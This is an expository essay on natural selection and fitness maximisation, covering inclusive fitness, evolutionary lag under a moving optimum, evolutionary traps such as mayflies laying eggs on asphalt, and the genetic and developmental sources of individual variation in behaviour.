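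In a population of stable size, the established type has a λ of 1. A rare mutant with a λ above 1 can spread, although it may die out by chance while it is still rare, and a mutant with a λ below 1 will disappear. Fitness in this sense is the rate at which a type invades a particular population, so it depends on what the other animals are doing. The lifetime count is still a useful shortcut. Gyllenberg and colleagues show that in a constant environment it exceeds 1 exactly when the growth rate is positive, so it can be used to tell whether a mutant can invade, although it can rank two successful mutants in the wrong order.

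Good and bad years that affect the whole population require another correction. A type that triples in good years and shrinks to a fifth of its size in equally common bad years has an average yearly growth factor of 1.6. But if good and bad years alternate, it shrinks to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its size every two years and eventually dies out.

### Whether selection maximises fitness

Knowing how to compute fitness does not establish that selection maximises it. McNamara and colleagues' explanation of behaviour needs all four of the assumptions described earlier: variation, inheritance, an effect on the number of surviving offspring, and a past environment like the present one. Without inheritance, for instance, voles that hide from hawks would still leave more young, but those young would be no more likely to hide than other voles. If the environment has changed, a biologist who measures fitness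 today is not measuring what shaped the animal.

Even when all four assumptions hold, the average fitness of a population can fall. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists three results that the statistician Patrick Moran proved in 1964 for a trait that depends on two genes:

- The average fitness of a population does not depend only on how common each version of each gene is.
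- The points at which the population stops changing are not, in general, points at which average fitness is at a maximum or minimum.
- Average fitness may fall from one generation to the next.

A case simpler than Moran's illustrates the first and third results. Suppose each individual in a sexual species carries one copy of each of two genes. One gene comes in versions *A* and *a*, and the other in versions *B* and *b*. Individuals with a matching pair, *AB* or *ab*, have a fitness of 2, and individuals with a mismatched pair have a fitness of 1. At first, half the population is *AB* and half is *ab*, so average fitness is 2. If they mate at random, half of the matings are between an *AB* and an *ab*. If the genes also reshuffle freely, half of the young from those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the new generation is therefore mismatched, and average fitness falls to 0.75 × 2 + 0.25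 × 1 = 1.75, even though every version of each gene is as common as before.

Selection on a gene depends on how well its present carriers survive and reproduce, not on the gene combinations in which it will occur in the next generation.

Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, describes how results like Moran's divided biologists. Ecology textbooks commonly assume that selection maximises fitness within certain constraints, while most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify this. Birch argues that the dispute involves four different claims.

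| | When the population has stopped changing | While the population is changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Average fitness of the population** | It is at a maximum | Selection pushes it upwards |
| **Fitness of each individual** | Every individual has the best feasible traits | Selection moves the population towards that point |

Moran's results count against both claims about average fitness. Behavioural ecologists mostly need the claim about individuals in a population that has stopped changing, which can be false even when average fitness is at its maximum. The usual example is sickle-cell anaemia. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a severe disease. If fitness is 0.8 with no copies, 1 with one and 0 with two, a randomly mating population settles at about 69% with no copies, 28% with one and 3% with two. Average fitness is then as high as random mating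 allows, but only the 28% with one copy have the traits that maximise fitness.

Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, equates the rate of increase in average fitness with the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes. George Price argued in 1972 that the theorem is exactly true but covers only the part of the change that would occur if the average effect of each version of a gene stayed the same. That part cannot be negative, because it equals a variance, but average fitness can still fall. In the example of the matching genes, that part is zero because everyone starts with the same fitness, yet average fitness falls by 0.25. Birch therefore rejects the idea that the theorem isolates the effect of selection. When selection makes a gene more common, it often alters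 the average effects of genes too, and the theorem leaves this out.

The biologist Peter Hammerstein defended the claim about individuals in 1996 by comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. Its early stops depend on genetic details, as with sickle-cell anaemia, but new mutations can start it moving again. For example, a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would spread. At the final stop, every individual would be doing the best it could given what the others were doing. Birch replies that whether a population reaches this stop is an empirical matter, because the environment has to stay the same for long enough and the right mutations must occur.

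Grafen, whose model of mink choices appeared above, has tried to make the comparison between an organism and a maximising agent more rigorous in a project he calls Formal Darwinism. He proved a set of links between changes in gene frequencies and the solution of an optimisation problem. For example, if every individual has the best feasible traits, there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on, and no feasible new trait would do better. If individuals differ in fitness, each gene becomes more or less common according to how strongly it is associated with fitness. Grafen concluded that biologists should generally expect something close to fitness maximisation.

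Birch accepts the proofs but not the conclusion. A population in which everyone has the best traits need not stay that way. If the best traits require two different versions of a gene, and everyone has both versions, half of the next generation will have two identical versions and be worse off. The links also don't show that a series of improvements ever reaches an end point. A second type may replace the first, a third may replace the second, and the first may then replace the third, as in rock, paper, scissors. Birch proposes that biologists give up the search for a universal principle, work out the conditions under which selection maximises fitness, and test whether those conditions held in the history of a particular trait.

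Gyllenberg and colleagues worked out some of these conditions. They call a function of an animal's traits an optimisation principle if maximising it gives the outcome of evolution whatever constraints apply. Such a function exists only if a single number can summarise how good a set of traits is in every relevant environment. This is true exactly when a single number can also summarise how good an environment is for every set of traits.

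One of their models describes a disease that spreads through a host population in which crowding reduces only births. A strain grows if β*S* > α + *d*, where *S* is the density of hosts that can still catch the disease, β is the rate at which the strain infects them, α is the extra death rate it causes and *d* is the death rate from other causes. Each strain therefore reduces *S* to (α + *d*)/β. Suppose this is 100 for one strain and 60 for another. The second strain can grow when *S* is 100 and reduces it to 60, which is too low for the first strain to survive. Evolution therefore minimises *S*. The authors call this a "pessimisation principle", because the worst environment in which any type can survive is the one that remains. If crowding instead raises the death rate of all hosts, and infected hosts add to the crowding, then no single number describes the environment and there is no optimisation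 principle.

They conclude that such principles are exceptions, but explain why optimisation models often work. When no mutant can invade, the established type has the highest fitness in the environment it has helped create. A biologist who measures that environment can therefore predict the animals' traits by maximising fitness within it. The same method cannot predict the effects of heavy fishing or a change in climate, because the environment will then change along with the animals. The calculation for the vole is safer because it takes the food supply and the number of predators as given. It provides a definite standard for a vole in those circumstances, though no single scale of fitness applies to all voles in all circumstances.

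### Inclusive fitness and the beneficiary

Some animals help others at a cost to their own reproduction, which a count of their own offspring would score as a mistake. William Hamilton explained in 1964 how selection can favour such behaviour. If helping costs the helper *c* offspring and gives another animal *b* additional offspring, then a gene for helping spreads when

*rb* > *c*,

where *r* is the relatedness of the two animals. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the gene if the helper carries it. It is about one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. An act that costs 1 offspring and provides 3 is therefore favoured between siblings (0.5 × 3 = 1.5) but not between cousins (0.125 × 3 = 0.375).

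An animal's inclusive fitness combines the effects of its behaviour on its own reproduction with the effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte, 2020) sets out a test, due to Okasha and Johannes Martens, of whether animals behave as though they maximised inclusive fitness. The test compares the conditions under which a trait evolves with those under which a rational agent would choose it. Suppose that two animals can each help the other, at a cost *c* to the helper and a benefit *b* to the recipient, and that each values its own offspring at 1 and the other's at *r*. If both help, each gets (*b* − *c*)(1 + *r*). If one stops helping, it gets *b* − *rc*. The first amount is larger exactly when *rb* > *c*, which is also the condition under which helping evolves, so the rational choice and the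 evolutionary outcome agree.

The agreement depends on costs and benefits being additive. If two helpers together produce an extra benefit that neither could produce alone, inclusive fitness calculated in this way no longer gives the right answer. The right answer then comes from a function that gives a weight of 1 − *r* to what the animal actually gets and *r* to what it would get if its partner acted the same way. Paternotte shows that this function works whenever two animals each choose between the same two actions.

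He argues that it fails when there are three levels of cooperation, because relatedness then affects the evolution of the most cooperative type but not the rational choice. The counterexample is weaker than he suggests, because by his own formulas the most cooperative type persists at any level of relatedness once it is common. Relatedness affects only how common it has to be before it can spread. He is still right that no one has yet found a function that animals appear to maximise in every social situation.

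A general version of Hamilton's rule holds without the assumption that effects add up, but it replaces *b* and *c* with statistical averages over the population. Okasha objects that an animal does not control these averages, so they can hardly be its goal. Paternotte thinks this objection goes too far, because it would also rule out relatedness, which biologists accept in the simpler rule even though it is a statistical quantity that no animal controls.

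Hamilton's rule raises the question of whether behaviour benefits the organism or its genes. A bird that gives up a brood to help its sister raise two more has fewer offspring of its own, but copies of the gene for helping may become more common, and in that sense the gene benefits. Gyllenberg and colleagues note that versions of a gene copy themselves as asexual organisms do, so the invasion rate defined above applies to them directly, even in species that reproduce sexually. A sexually reproducing organism does not copy itself, because it passes on only part of its genes. But it is the organism that perceives a hawk and runs, and that has a strategy such as staying in cover.

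For most behaviour, the choice between the two descriptions makes no difference. A gene that makes voles better at avoiding hawks spreads by helping the voles that carry it. The descriptions differ when a gene gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm. Suppose a gene gets into 90% of a male's sperm instead of the usual 50% but reduces his fertility by a fifth. For every 100 young that a normal male fathers, he fathers 80, and 72 of them inherit the gene. An ordinary gene in a normal male reaches only 50, so the first gene spreads initially even though it harms every male that carries it. Grafen's links exclude such genes by assumption. An organism's inclusive fitness is therefore a good standard for its behaviour only when its genes get fair shares of its eggs or sperm.

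### What "should" means here

A biologist who writes that a well-fed vole should stay in cover means that staying leads to more expected offspring than leaving. The biologist is using "should" as in "a kite should be light", to rate an option by a standard without implying that the standard matters to the vole.

Pierce and Ollason object even to this use, because it treats animals as if someone had designed them to solve a problem. The vertebrate eye, for example, contributed to survival at each stage of its evolution, but what it did and how it contributed kept changing, so the eye was never the solution to one fixed problem. In a reply printed with their article, Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel answer that the meaning of fitness varies between fields but is definite within any particular model, and that the justification for using the term is practical. The vole model specifies the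 animal's options, their consequences and the scale, so the claim that the vole should stay doesn't require a designer or a fixed problem throughout the history of voles.

The fitness standard does not give the vole a reason to do anything. If a vole has reasons, they come from what it feels and wants, such as hunger or fear. People can learn what would increase their fitness, but knowing this does not oblige them to want to increase it. Someone who prefers to have no children may have fitness close to zero without making any mistake about how to live.

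Fitness is not a moral standard either. Selection may favour a mother rat that kills her malformed young, which can explain why the behaviour is common but does not make it good. The food-loving vole's loss of 0.7 offspring does not measure how well its life goes. A standard for the vole's welfare would have to count its pain, fear and enjoyment of food, and might rank the same two options differently.

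## Evolutionary lag and objectives fitted to a past environment

Selection works through births and deaths that have already happened, so an animal's inherited rules lag behind changes in its environment. In *Constraints on Perfection*, the biologist Richard Dawkins lists this delay first among the reasons animals fall short of perfect adaptation. For example, rolling into a ball protects a hedgehog well against predators but very badly against cars.

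Dawkins discusses the gannet, a seabird that normally lays one egg. When a researcher added a second egg to the nest, the parents managed to rear both chicks. The ornithologist David Lack suggested that laying one egg evolved when food was scarcer. Lack proposed this only after the awkward result, but Dawkins considers it plausible and testable. The experiment alone doesn't show that laying one egg is a mistake, since raising a second chick may reduce the parents' chance of surviving to breed again. To find out, a biologist would have to compare the parents' whole reproductive value after raising one chick and after raising two.

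Moths that fly into candles are a more complicated case because there are two competing explanations. In both, a rule that worked under natural light fails near a lamp. Recent evidence favours a reflex that makes insects turn their backs towards the light, which normally keeps them upright because the sky is brighter than the ground. Samuel Fabian, Yash Sondhi and colleagues reported in 2024 that insects filmed near lamps do this. The older explanation is based on navigation. Many insects steer by the moon or stars, whose rays are practically parallel, so an insect that keeps them at an angle of 30° flies in a straight line. A candle's rays spread out from a point, so the same rule would take the insect along a spiral into the flame.

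Dawkins points out that the puzzle depends partly on how one describes the behaviour. It is hard to see why selection would produce moths that seek out flames, but easy to see why it would produce moths that keep a fixed angle to the light. To identify a moth's operative objective, an observer should therefore look for a rule that also covers its behaviour away from candles.

### The moving-optimum model

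How far a population falls behind depends on how fast its environment changes and how fast it can evolve. The standard model comes from work by Michael Lynch, Russell Lande and Reinhard Bürger in the 1990s. It describes a measurable, heritable trait, such as the date a bird starts to lay. Fitness is highest at one value of the trait, the optimum, and falls on both sides in a bell-shaped curve, a pattern biologists call stabilising selection. The optimum moves by a fixed amount *k* each generation, as the best laying date might if springs kept getting warmer.

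Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, show that the population's average closes a fixed fraction of its distance from the optimum in each generation. This fraction is *G*/*V*, where *G* is the heritable variance of the trait and *V* is the effective width of the fitness curve. A large *V* means weak selection. At first the population hardly moves and the optimum pulls ahead. But selection becomes stronger as the distance grows, until the population moves as fast as the optimum. The lag *L* then stays constant, because the amount gained each generation, *LG*/*V*, equals *k*. This gives

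*L* = *kV*/*G*,

and the lag reduces the logarithm of the population's average fitness by

*L*²/2*V*.

The unit of measurement is the standard deviation that differences in food, weather and other external conditions would produce among genetically identical individuals. *G* and *V* are in squares of this unit. With *V* = 21 and *G* = 0.4, the results for slow and fast change are:

| | Slow change | Fast change |
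|---|---|---|
| Movement of the optimum per generation | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Steady lag | 0.02 × 21 / 0.4 = 1.05 | 0.1 × 21 / 0.4 = 5.25 |
| Loss in log fitness | 1.05² / 42 = 0.026 | 5.25² / 42 = 0.656 |
| Fitness compared with a population centred on the optimum | 97.4% | 52% |

When the optimum moves five times as fast, the lag is five times as large and the loss in log fitness is twenty-five times as large. The slow change reduces the population's fitness by about 2.6%, which would be hard to detect in the field, but the fast change threatens the population's existence. Because individuals vary around the average, even a population centred on the optimum has an average survival of only about 97% of the maximum. The lag under the fast change reduces this to 52% of its value, or about 50% of the maximum. If each individual produces two young, one survives on average, and the population only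 just replaces itself.

In this example the population closes about 1.9% of the gap per generation, so the lag would halve roughly every 36 generations if the optimum stopped moving.

*V* includes both the width of the fitness curve for individuals and the spread of the trait within the population. Some versions leave out the heritable part of that spread. For example, *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* quotes a formula from Lynch and Lande that would give a lag of 1.03 instead of 1.05 for the slow change.

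Weaker selection makes the loss larger. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain that on a flatter fitness curve a population has to fall further behind before selection moves it fast enough to keep up. If *V* doubles and *G* stays the same, both the lag and the loss double. But weaker selection also tends to preserve more heritable variation, which can offset the effect.

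The model assumes a large population that mates at random, a single trait affected by many genes, a steady trend and a constant *G*, and it leaves out learning and other ways an individual can adjust to its surroundings. Several of these assumptions strongly affect the results. According to Kopp and Matuszewski, a moving optimum can raise *G* up to fourfold in populations with an effective size above 5,000, but has little effect on it below 200 to 300. In the example of fast change, a fourfold increase would cut the lag from 5.25 to about 1.4. *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* finds that even slow, undirected movement of the optimum can greatly increase heritable variation. But Bürger and Krall report that mild random fluctuations around a steady trend can shorten the expected time to extinction by a factor of ten or more.

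Kopp and Matuszewski think that populations can rarely sustain genetic change faster than about 0.1 standard deviations of the trait per generation. Faster change does occur, but often many individuals die. During one drought, the average beak size in a population of Darwin's finches changed by 0.66 standard deviations while 85% of the birds died.

Researchers have also used the model to interpret the effects of climate change. Great tits in a Dutch population need to time their breeding to match the peak supply of caterpillars. According to Kopp and Matuszewski, Phillip Gienapp and colleagues predicted that even mild warming would shift the best laying date nearly as fast as the population could sustain. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* applied the model to many wild populations. Selection on the timing of seasonal events was present across the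 studies but did not strengthen or weaken over the years. This fits a steady lag, since a growing lag would normally make selection stronger.

### Evolutionary traps

A new object can immediately cause a large error if it provides a stronger cue than anything in the animal's past. Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when a rapid change in the environment leads animals to choose a harmful option although a better one is still available. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a similar change between a system's training data and the situations it meets later.

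Mayflies near Budapest are a well-studied example. Light reflected from a flat water surface vibrates mostly horizontally, and many insects use this polarisation to find water. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) reports that six species swarmed, mated and laid eggs on a road a few metres from the creek where they had hatched. To find what attracted the insects, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road, each 1 metre by 2 metres, and changed their positions at random. They counted the insects that landed on a 10-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds.

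On one evening in May 1996, fourteen such counts of one species totalled 530 landings on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. Polarisation could explain the difference. Light reflected from the black plastic was 55% polarised, compared with 9% for matt black cloth and 3% for the foil. Dry asphalt reached 31% and wet asphalt 51%. Darkness could not explain the difference, because the cloth was similar in brightness to the black plastic but attracted hardly any mayflies in later tests. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that its reflection was no longer horizontally polarised, the mayflies did not swarm around it.

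A female's egg packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none survive on the road. Her operative objective when she chooses a surface is therefore close to strong horizontal polarisation, while the external criterion is the number of eggs that survive. The experiments are convincing evidence for the cue but weaker evidence of harm to the population, because the counts may include the same insect several times and do not show what share of females lay on the road instead of in the creek.

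The evidence on beetles and beer bottles is much thinner. Crew's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* reports that the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found several male beetles trying to mate with discarded bottles in Dongara, Western Australia, in September 1981. Males of this glossy, golden-brown species fly 1 to 2 metres above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) describes a test in which Gwynne and Rentz then put four bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes. In all, six males mounted bottles and stayed there until the researchers removed them. National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences* adds that ants can attack a male while he is on a bottle. But a test with four bottles and six males cannot show which feature of the glass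 attracted the beetles, or how many matings the population lost.

A strong preference for a cue can be worse than no preference. Suppose a bird can nest in any of ten fields. Nine are safe, but in the tenth a mower destroys every nest. The farmer fertilises that field, so it also has the greenest grass, which used to be a sign of a good place to nest.

- A bird that chooses at random nests in the mown field 10% of the time.
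- A bird that favours the greenest field two to one over each of the others nests there 2 times in 11, or about 18% of the time.
- A bird that favours it a hundred to one nests there 100 times in 109, or about 92% of the time.

The strongest preference would have been the most successful before the farmer bought fertiliser and a mower. But indifference is not always better. Most of the ground near a creek is dry, so a mayfly that laid its eggs at random would lose most of them even without a road.

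Traps can also become more dangerous as a population shrinks. In a large population, some birds have to settle for less attractive fields because others have taken the greenest one. When fewer birds are left, a larger share of them can nest in the greenest field, which is the one that gets mown.

Some populations appear to be adapting to escape a trap. In a 2016 study, Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert collected young ermine moth caterpillars from ten populations, some in areas with decades of light pollution and others in areas with dark skies. They raised the caterpillars under the same conditions and tested whether the adults flew to a light. Moths from the light-polluted areas did so significantly less often. The difference is probably inherited, although conditions before the caterpillars were collected might also have contributed. Altermatt and Ebert expected the change to have a drawback,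 because moths that fly to lights less often may also be less mobile in general and worse at finding food.

Behaviour can also adjust to a changed environment without genetic change. In *Why we need ecology and evolution for a better understanding*, Mensah, Freitas and colleagues mention a population of common terns that advanced its spring arrival by 9.3 days over 27 years. They list genetic evolution, individual flexibility and the lasting effects of early life as possible causes of such shifts in migration. Earlier arrival alone therefore doesn't show that the inherited rule has changed.

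### Human appetite for sugar and fat

According to the usual mismatch explanation of human diets, the taste for sugar and fat that helped our ancestors now does harm because energy-rich food is cheap and always available.

There is good evidence that this taste is an adaptation. Newborns respond with pleasure to sugar before they could have learned what it does for them. Comparisons between species also suggest that selection adjusts taste to diet. Cats, which live on meat, no longer have a working copy of a gene needed to taste sweetness.

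It is harder to test whether the taste now does harm. In 2025, Amanda McGrosky, Herman Pontzer and colleagues compared the energy use of more than 4,000 adults in 34 populations, from hunter-gatherers to office workers. After adjusting for body size, they found that people in richer countries used only slightly less energy, and that this explained only a small part of the difference in obesity. This suggests that the main change is in what and how much people eat, as the mismatch explanation predicts. But other differences between the populations could also explain the result.

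In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues reported an experiment in which twenty adults lived in a research clinic for four weeks. They ate highly processed food for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. On the processed diet they ate about 500 more calories a day and gained about 0.9 kilograms, and on the other diet they lost about the same amount. This is strong evidence that a change in the food supply can quickly lead people to overeat.

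It also counts against the simplest version of the mismatch explanation. Hall and colleagues matched the meals they offered for sugar, fat, fibre and total calories, so a taste for sugar and fat alone cannot explain the difference. Other features, such as how quickly people can eat the food or how many calories each bite contains, probably matter too. Sugar was also not always scarce. The Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, eat a lot of honey and are rarely obese.

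Another objection, from the biologist John Speakman, is that if famines had strongly favoured genes for gaining weight, almost everyone would carry them by now, yet many people surrounded by cheap food do not become obese. This counts against the theory that famine selected for storing fat. It counts less against the claim that people evolved to enjoy energy-rich food, since people who share that taste may still differ in how much they eat.

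Harm to health is also different from a loss of fitness. Diabetes and heart disease often develop after people have had their children, and birth control now has a large influence on how many children they have. There is strong evidence that modern food leads many people to eat more than is good for their health, but much weaker evidence that this reduces their number of descendants. The human diet is therefore a better example of a mismatch with health than with fitness.

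### When an apparent error is not an error

Mensah and colleagues object that biologists often call behaviour "misdirected" merely because it differs from what they expected. Such behaviour may reduce fitness, increase it or make no difference, and they argue that nobody can tell which without measuring how often it occurs and how it affects fitness.

Several of their examples come from parental care. Male sticklebacks steal eggs from rivals' nests and put them in their own. Females prefer to lay in nests that already contain eggs, so the thief gains matings from what looks like wasted care for another male's young. When food is short, great tits feed their biggest chicks and neglect smaller ones that beg more. The parents may be saving the chicks most likely to survive, although they seem to be ignoring need.

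Other errors do little harm. Males of one poison frog species carry their tadpoles to water, and they will also carry unrelated tadpoles that an experimenter puts in their terrarium. In the wild, a male rarely finds another frog's tadpoles in his own territory, so he can treat every tadpole there as his own and avoid rejecting his young by mistake.

Dawkins makes a similar point about moths. Suppose that lamps kill 2% of moths, and that telling lamps from stars would reduce a moth's offspring by 3%, perhaps because it would have to fly more slowly. Selection would then favour moths that mistake lamps for stars. If more lamps raised the deaths to 5%, selection would favour moths that can tell the difference, and the old rule would be out of date, although the behaviour at the lamp looks the same in both cases.

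Different measurements would support each reading:

| Reading | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| The rule is out of date | It works well without the new object. With the object present, animals that respond to it less leave more descendants. |
| The error is a tolerable by-product | Each error does harm, but animals that avoid it lose at least as much in other ways. |
| The behaviour is adaptive | Animals that show it leave more descendants once delayed benefits are included. |
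| The behaviour is neutral | Animals that show it leave as many descendants as those that do not. |

Mensah and colleagues recommend starting from the assumption that unexpected behaviour has no effect on fitness. This helps guard against inventing a benefit for everything an animal does, but a study that finds no effect may be too small to detect one. Few field studies could detect an advantage of 1 in 1,000, yet Dawkins cites a calculation by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showing that an advantage this small could carry a rare mutation through a typical population in a few thousand generations.

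A female mayfly that lays all her eggs on asphalt loses all of them. It is less clear whether selection now favours a weaker attraction to polarised light, since such a female might avoid the road but also miss the creek. To find out, researchers would need to follow females that differ in their response to polarised light and compare how many of their eggs hatch, both near roads and away from them.

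## Individual variation and the errors selection leaves in place

Female mayflies would differ in how strongly they respond to polarised light even if no roads had been built beside creeks. In a constant environment, females with one particular strength of response would leave the most surviving young. Selection would keep the population's average near that strength, but most females' responses would still be noticeably stronger or weaker.

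### Where the differences come from

One source of variation is a balance between mutation and selection. *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* describes the standard model, in which many genes each add a small amount to a trait. When the population's average is at the optimum, selection acts mainly against variation. *Effect of population structure and stabilizing selection on quantitative genetic variation* (2026) explains that this puts the rarer version of each gene at a disadvantage. If a version shifts the trait by *a*, selection against it has strength *s* = *a*²/2*V*, the same quadratic loss used for evolutionary lag. Mutation recreates the version at rate μ per generation, so its frequency settles at about μ/*s*.

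With *V* = 21, a shift of 0.3 gives *s* = 0.0021. At a mutation rate of 6.6 per million, an estimate from fruit flies for a stretch of DNA about as long as a gene, the version settles at a frequency of about 0.3%. A version with twice the effect meets four times the selection and is a quarter as common, so it contributes the same amount to the variance. The heritable variance therefore depends on the number of genes *L* but not on the size of their effects:

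*G* = 4*L*μ*V*.

A hundred genes would account for about 5% of the variation in the trait, and a thousand for about 36%. Biologists usually find between 10% and 60%, so the model needs hundreds of genes for each trait. Many of those genes must also affect other traits. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (2010) points out that this exposes new mutations to additional selection, which removes them faster and leaves less variation than the formula predicts. Mutation in a perfectly constant environment probably can't explain all the variation in nature, and slow movement of the optimum may explain some of the rest.

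Genes with several effects also make it harder for selection to optimise each behaviour. If one gene makes a fish both bolder towards predators and more aggressive towards rivals, selection may produce a compromise that is suboptimal for both behaviours. Dawkins doubts that such compromises are permanent, because other genes can evolve that reduce the harmful effect and keep the useful one.

Sexual reproduction adds variation too, because two parents with the best traits can have offspring that lack them, as with the sickle-cell gene. Selection favours a gene for its average effect across all the bodies that carry it, so Dawkins considers some proportion of "bad bodies" almost inevitable.

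Even genetically identical animals raised in identical conditions differ, because development is partly random. *Wanted* (Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues, 2026) calls this developmental noise. Early conditions also matter. *Variation in Decision Making* (Dall, Gosling and colleagues, 2012) describes a hypothesis that children whose mothers were short of food during pregnancy grow up to crave energy-rich food and store more fat. If so, two people with the same genes could have different tastes because of what their mothers ate.

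Individuals learn from different experiences. Dall and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose repeatedly between a certain 3 points and an 80% chance of 4. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, but the typical person took it only about 60% of the time. Models that fit such results assume that people rely on about four remembered outcomes. The gamble looks better to someone who remembers four wins, the options look equal after three, and the certain points look better after fewer. If people break ties at random, they gamble 61% of the time, close to the observed rate. Two people who both want as many points as possible can therefore choose differently because they remember different trials.

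### How much of the difference lasts

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that comes from the additive effects of genes. Dochtermann, Schwab and colleagues (2019), in *The Heritability of Behavior*, combined 476 estimates from 101 studies of animals and found an average of 0.235. Migration and dispersal had the highest figure, 0.456, although from only 15 estimates. Foraging was among the lowest, at 0.196.

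Heritability can be low because genes matter little, or because each animal's behaviour varies a lot from one occasion to the next. To separate the two, researchers test the same animals repeatedly and calculate repeatability, the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between individuals. In *The contribution of additive genetic variation to personality variation*, Dochtermann, Schwab and Sih (2015) found an average repeatability of 0.29 and an average heritability of 0.14 across 70 pairs of estimates. They estimated that additive genetic effects account for about 52% of the lasting differences, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 70%. Most of the rest probably comes from parents, early nutrition and other lasting influences.

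Dall and colleagues give a higher average repeatability, 0.37, from a larger survey. They also describe a study in which 84 sticklebacks from 12 Welsh populations were each tested twice for boldness. Differences between populations made up 9.4% of the variation, differences between fish of the same population 41.2%, and differences between the two tests of the same fish 49.4%. The last figure includes measurement error as well as real changes in behaviour.

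Some differences are much more consistent. *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies* (2026) reports correlations above 0.94 between the boldness of individual guppies in different contexts, after allowing for variation within individuals, although the fish became less bold as they aged. The correlations are good evidence of a lasting difference in behaviour, though not necessarily of a difference in objective.

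### Different objectives or different states

A hungry vole that leaves cover and a well-fed vole that stays may be following the same rule. In the earlier example, a vole that maximises its reproductive value should leave cover at any risk of death up to 37.5% when its reserves are low, but only up to 6% when they are high. Suppose vole A gives food twice its proper weight. The table shows the highest risk each vole would accept.

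| | Both voles maximise reproductive value | Vole A gives food double weight |
|---|---|---|
| A hungry | 37.5% | 75% |
| A fed | 6% | 12% |
| B hungry | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| B fed | 6% | 6% |

If an experimenter tests vole A when it is hungry and vole B when it is fed, A will be bolder whether the two share a rule and differ only in hunger or A gives food more weight. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter should bring both voles to the same level of reserves, test each several times with different signs of danger, and then repeat the tests at another level. The difference between the voles will disappear if it came only from hunger, but A will remain bolder at both levels if it gives food more weight.

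A difference that remains could still come from something the experimenter did not control. A may accept more risk because no hawk has ever attacked it, or because it sees hawks less well. The experimenter could test the first explanation by giving both voles the same experience of danger, and the second by testing their eyesight. Raising their young under the same conditions would show whether the difference is inherited.

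Animals that inherit differences in behaviour may still follow the same rule. Dall and colleagues discuss the idea that animals with good prospects should be cautious because they have more to lose. In house mice, females with one copy of a gene variant called *t* have higher expected fitness than ordinary females, whereas males with one copy have lower expected fitness than ordinary males. The variant has no known direct effect on behaviour, but if all the mice follow the same rule, it should make females more cautious and males bolder. Early results from an experiment generally agreed with this prediction. These mice may therefore differ in boldness all their lives while weighing risk against future offspring in the same way.

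Behaviour can also preserve the difference in state that caused it. An animal that happens to find food early may grow stronger, win more contests and so remain well fed.

Dall and colleagues admit that the distinction is partly a matter of description. One can always suppose that two animals differ in some unobserved state, and can even treat sex as an input to one rule that males and females share. For practical purposes, they recommend counting a difference as variation in decision-making if it is systematic and no obvious difference in state or surroundings explains it. By that standard, researchers have found variation in many species, but few of the figures above show how much of it is in what animals value rather than in what they perceive, remember or can do.

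### Why small errors persist

Suppose an inherited error in an animal's objective moves its behaviour a distance *d* from the optimum. This reduces fitness by about *d*²/(2*V*), so with *V* = 21 an error of 0.1 reduces fitness by 0.01/42, or about 0.00024. An error of 0.5 reduces it by about 0.006.

Genetic drift is the random change in how common a gene is because some of its carriers have good or bad luck. According to *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, selection cannot remove a harmful version of a gene unless the disadvantage it causes exceeds the power of drift. This power is 1/*N* in organisms with one copy of each gene, where *N* is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same effect. In animals with two copies it is 1/(2*N*), which is 0.0005 for an effective size of 1,000. The disadvantage caused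 by the error of 0.1 is below this level, and the disadvantage caused by the error of 0.5 is well above it.

The boundary is gradual, and *GTDrift* (2024) uses a threshold of 1/*N*, twice as high. According to a standard formula, a new mutation in this population that reduces fitness by 0.00024 per copy is about 60% as likely as a harmless one to eventually spread to every animal. A mutation that reduces fitness by 0.006 per copy is about a billionth as likely as a harmless one to do so.

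The smallest error that selection can reliably oppose is about √(*V*/*N*), or 0.14 in this population. In a population a hundred times larger it is 0.014, so larger populations should have smaller errors.

Larger errors don't disappear completely either, because mutation keeps producing them. At the mutation rate used above, a version of a gene that causes an error of 0.5 would have a frequency of about 0.1%. If a hundred genes can each cause such an error, about one animal in five would carry at least one of these versions.

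Drift also moves the population's average. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, modelled populations under constant selection towards a fixed optimum. If mutations are equally likely in both directions and enough genes affect the trait, the average distance from the optimum in animals with two copies of each gene is

1/√(4π*Ns*), with *s* = 1/2*V*.

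For *N* = 1,000 and *V* = 21, this is about 0.06. The average drifts to either side of the optimum over time, so separate populations with the same optimum will differ slightly. If mutations more often push the trait in one direction, the average tends to stay on that side. The model assumes the genes do not reshuffle, so it applies most directly to asexual species.

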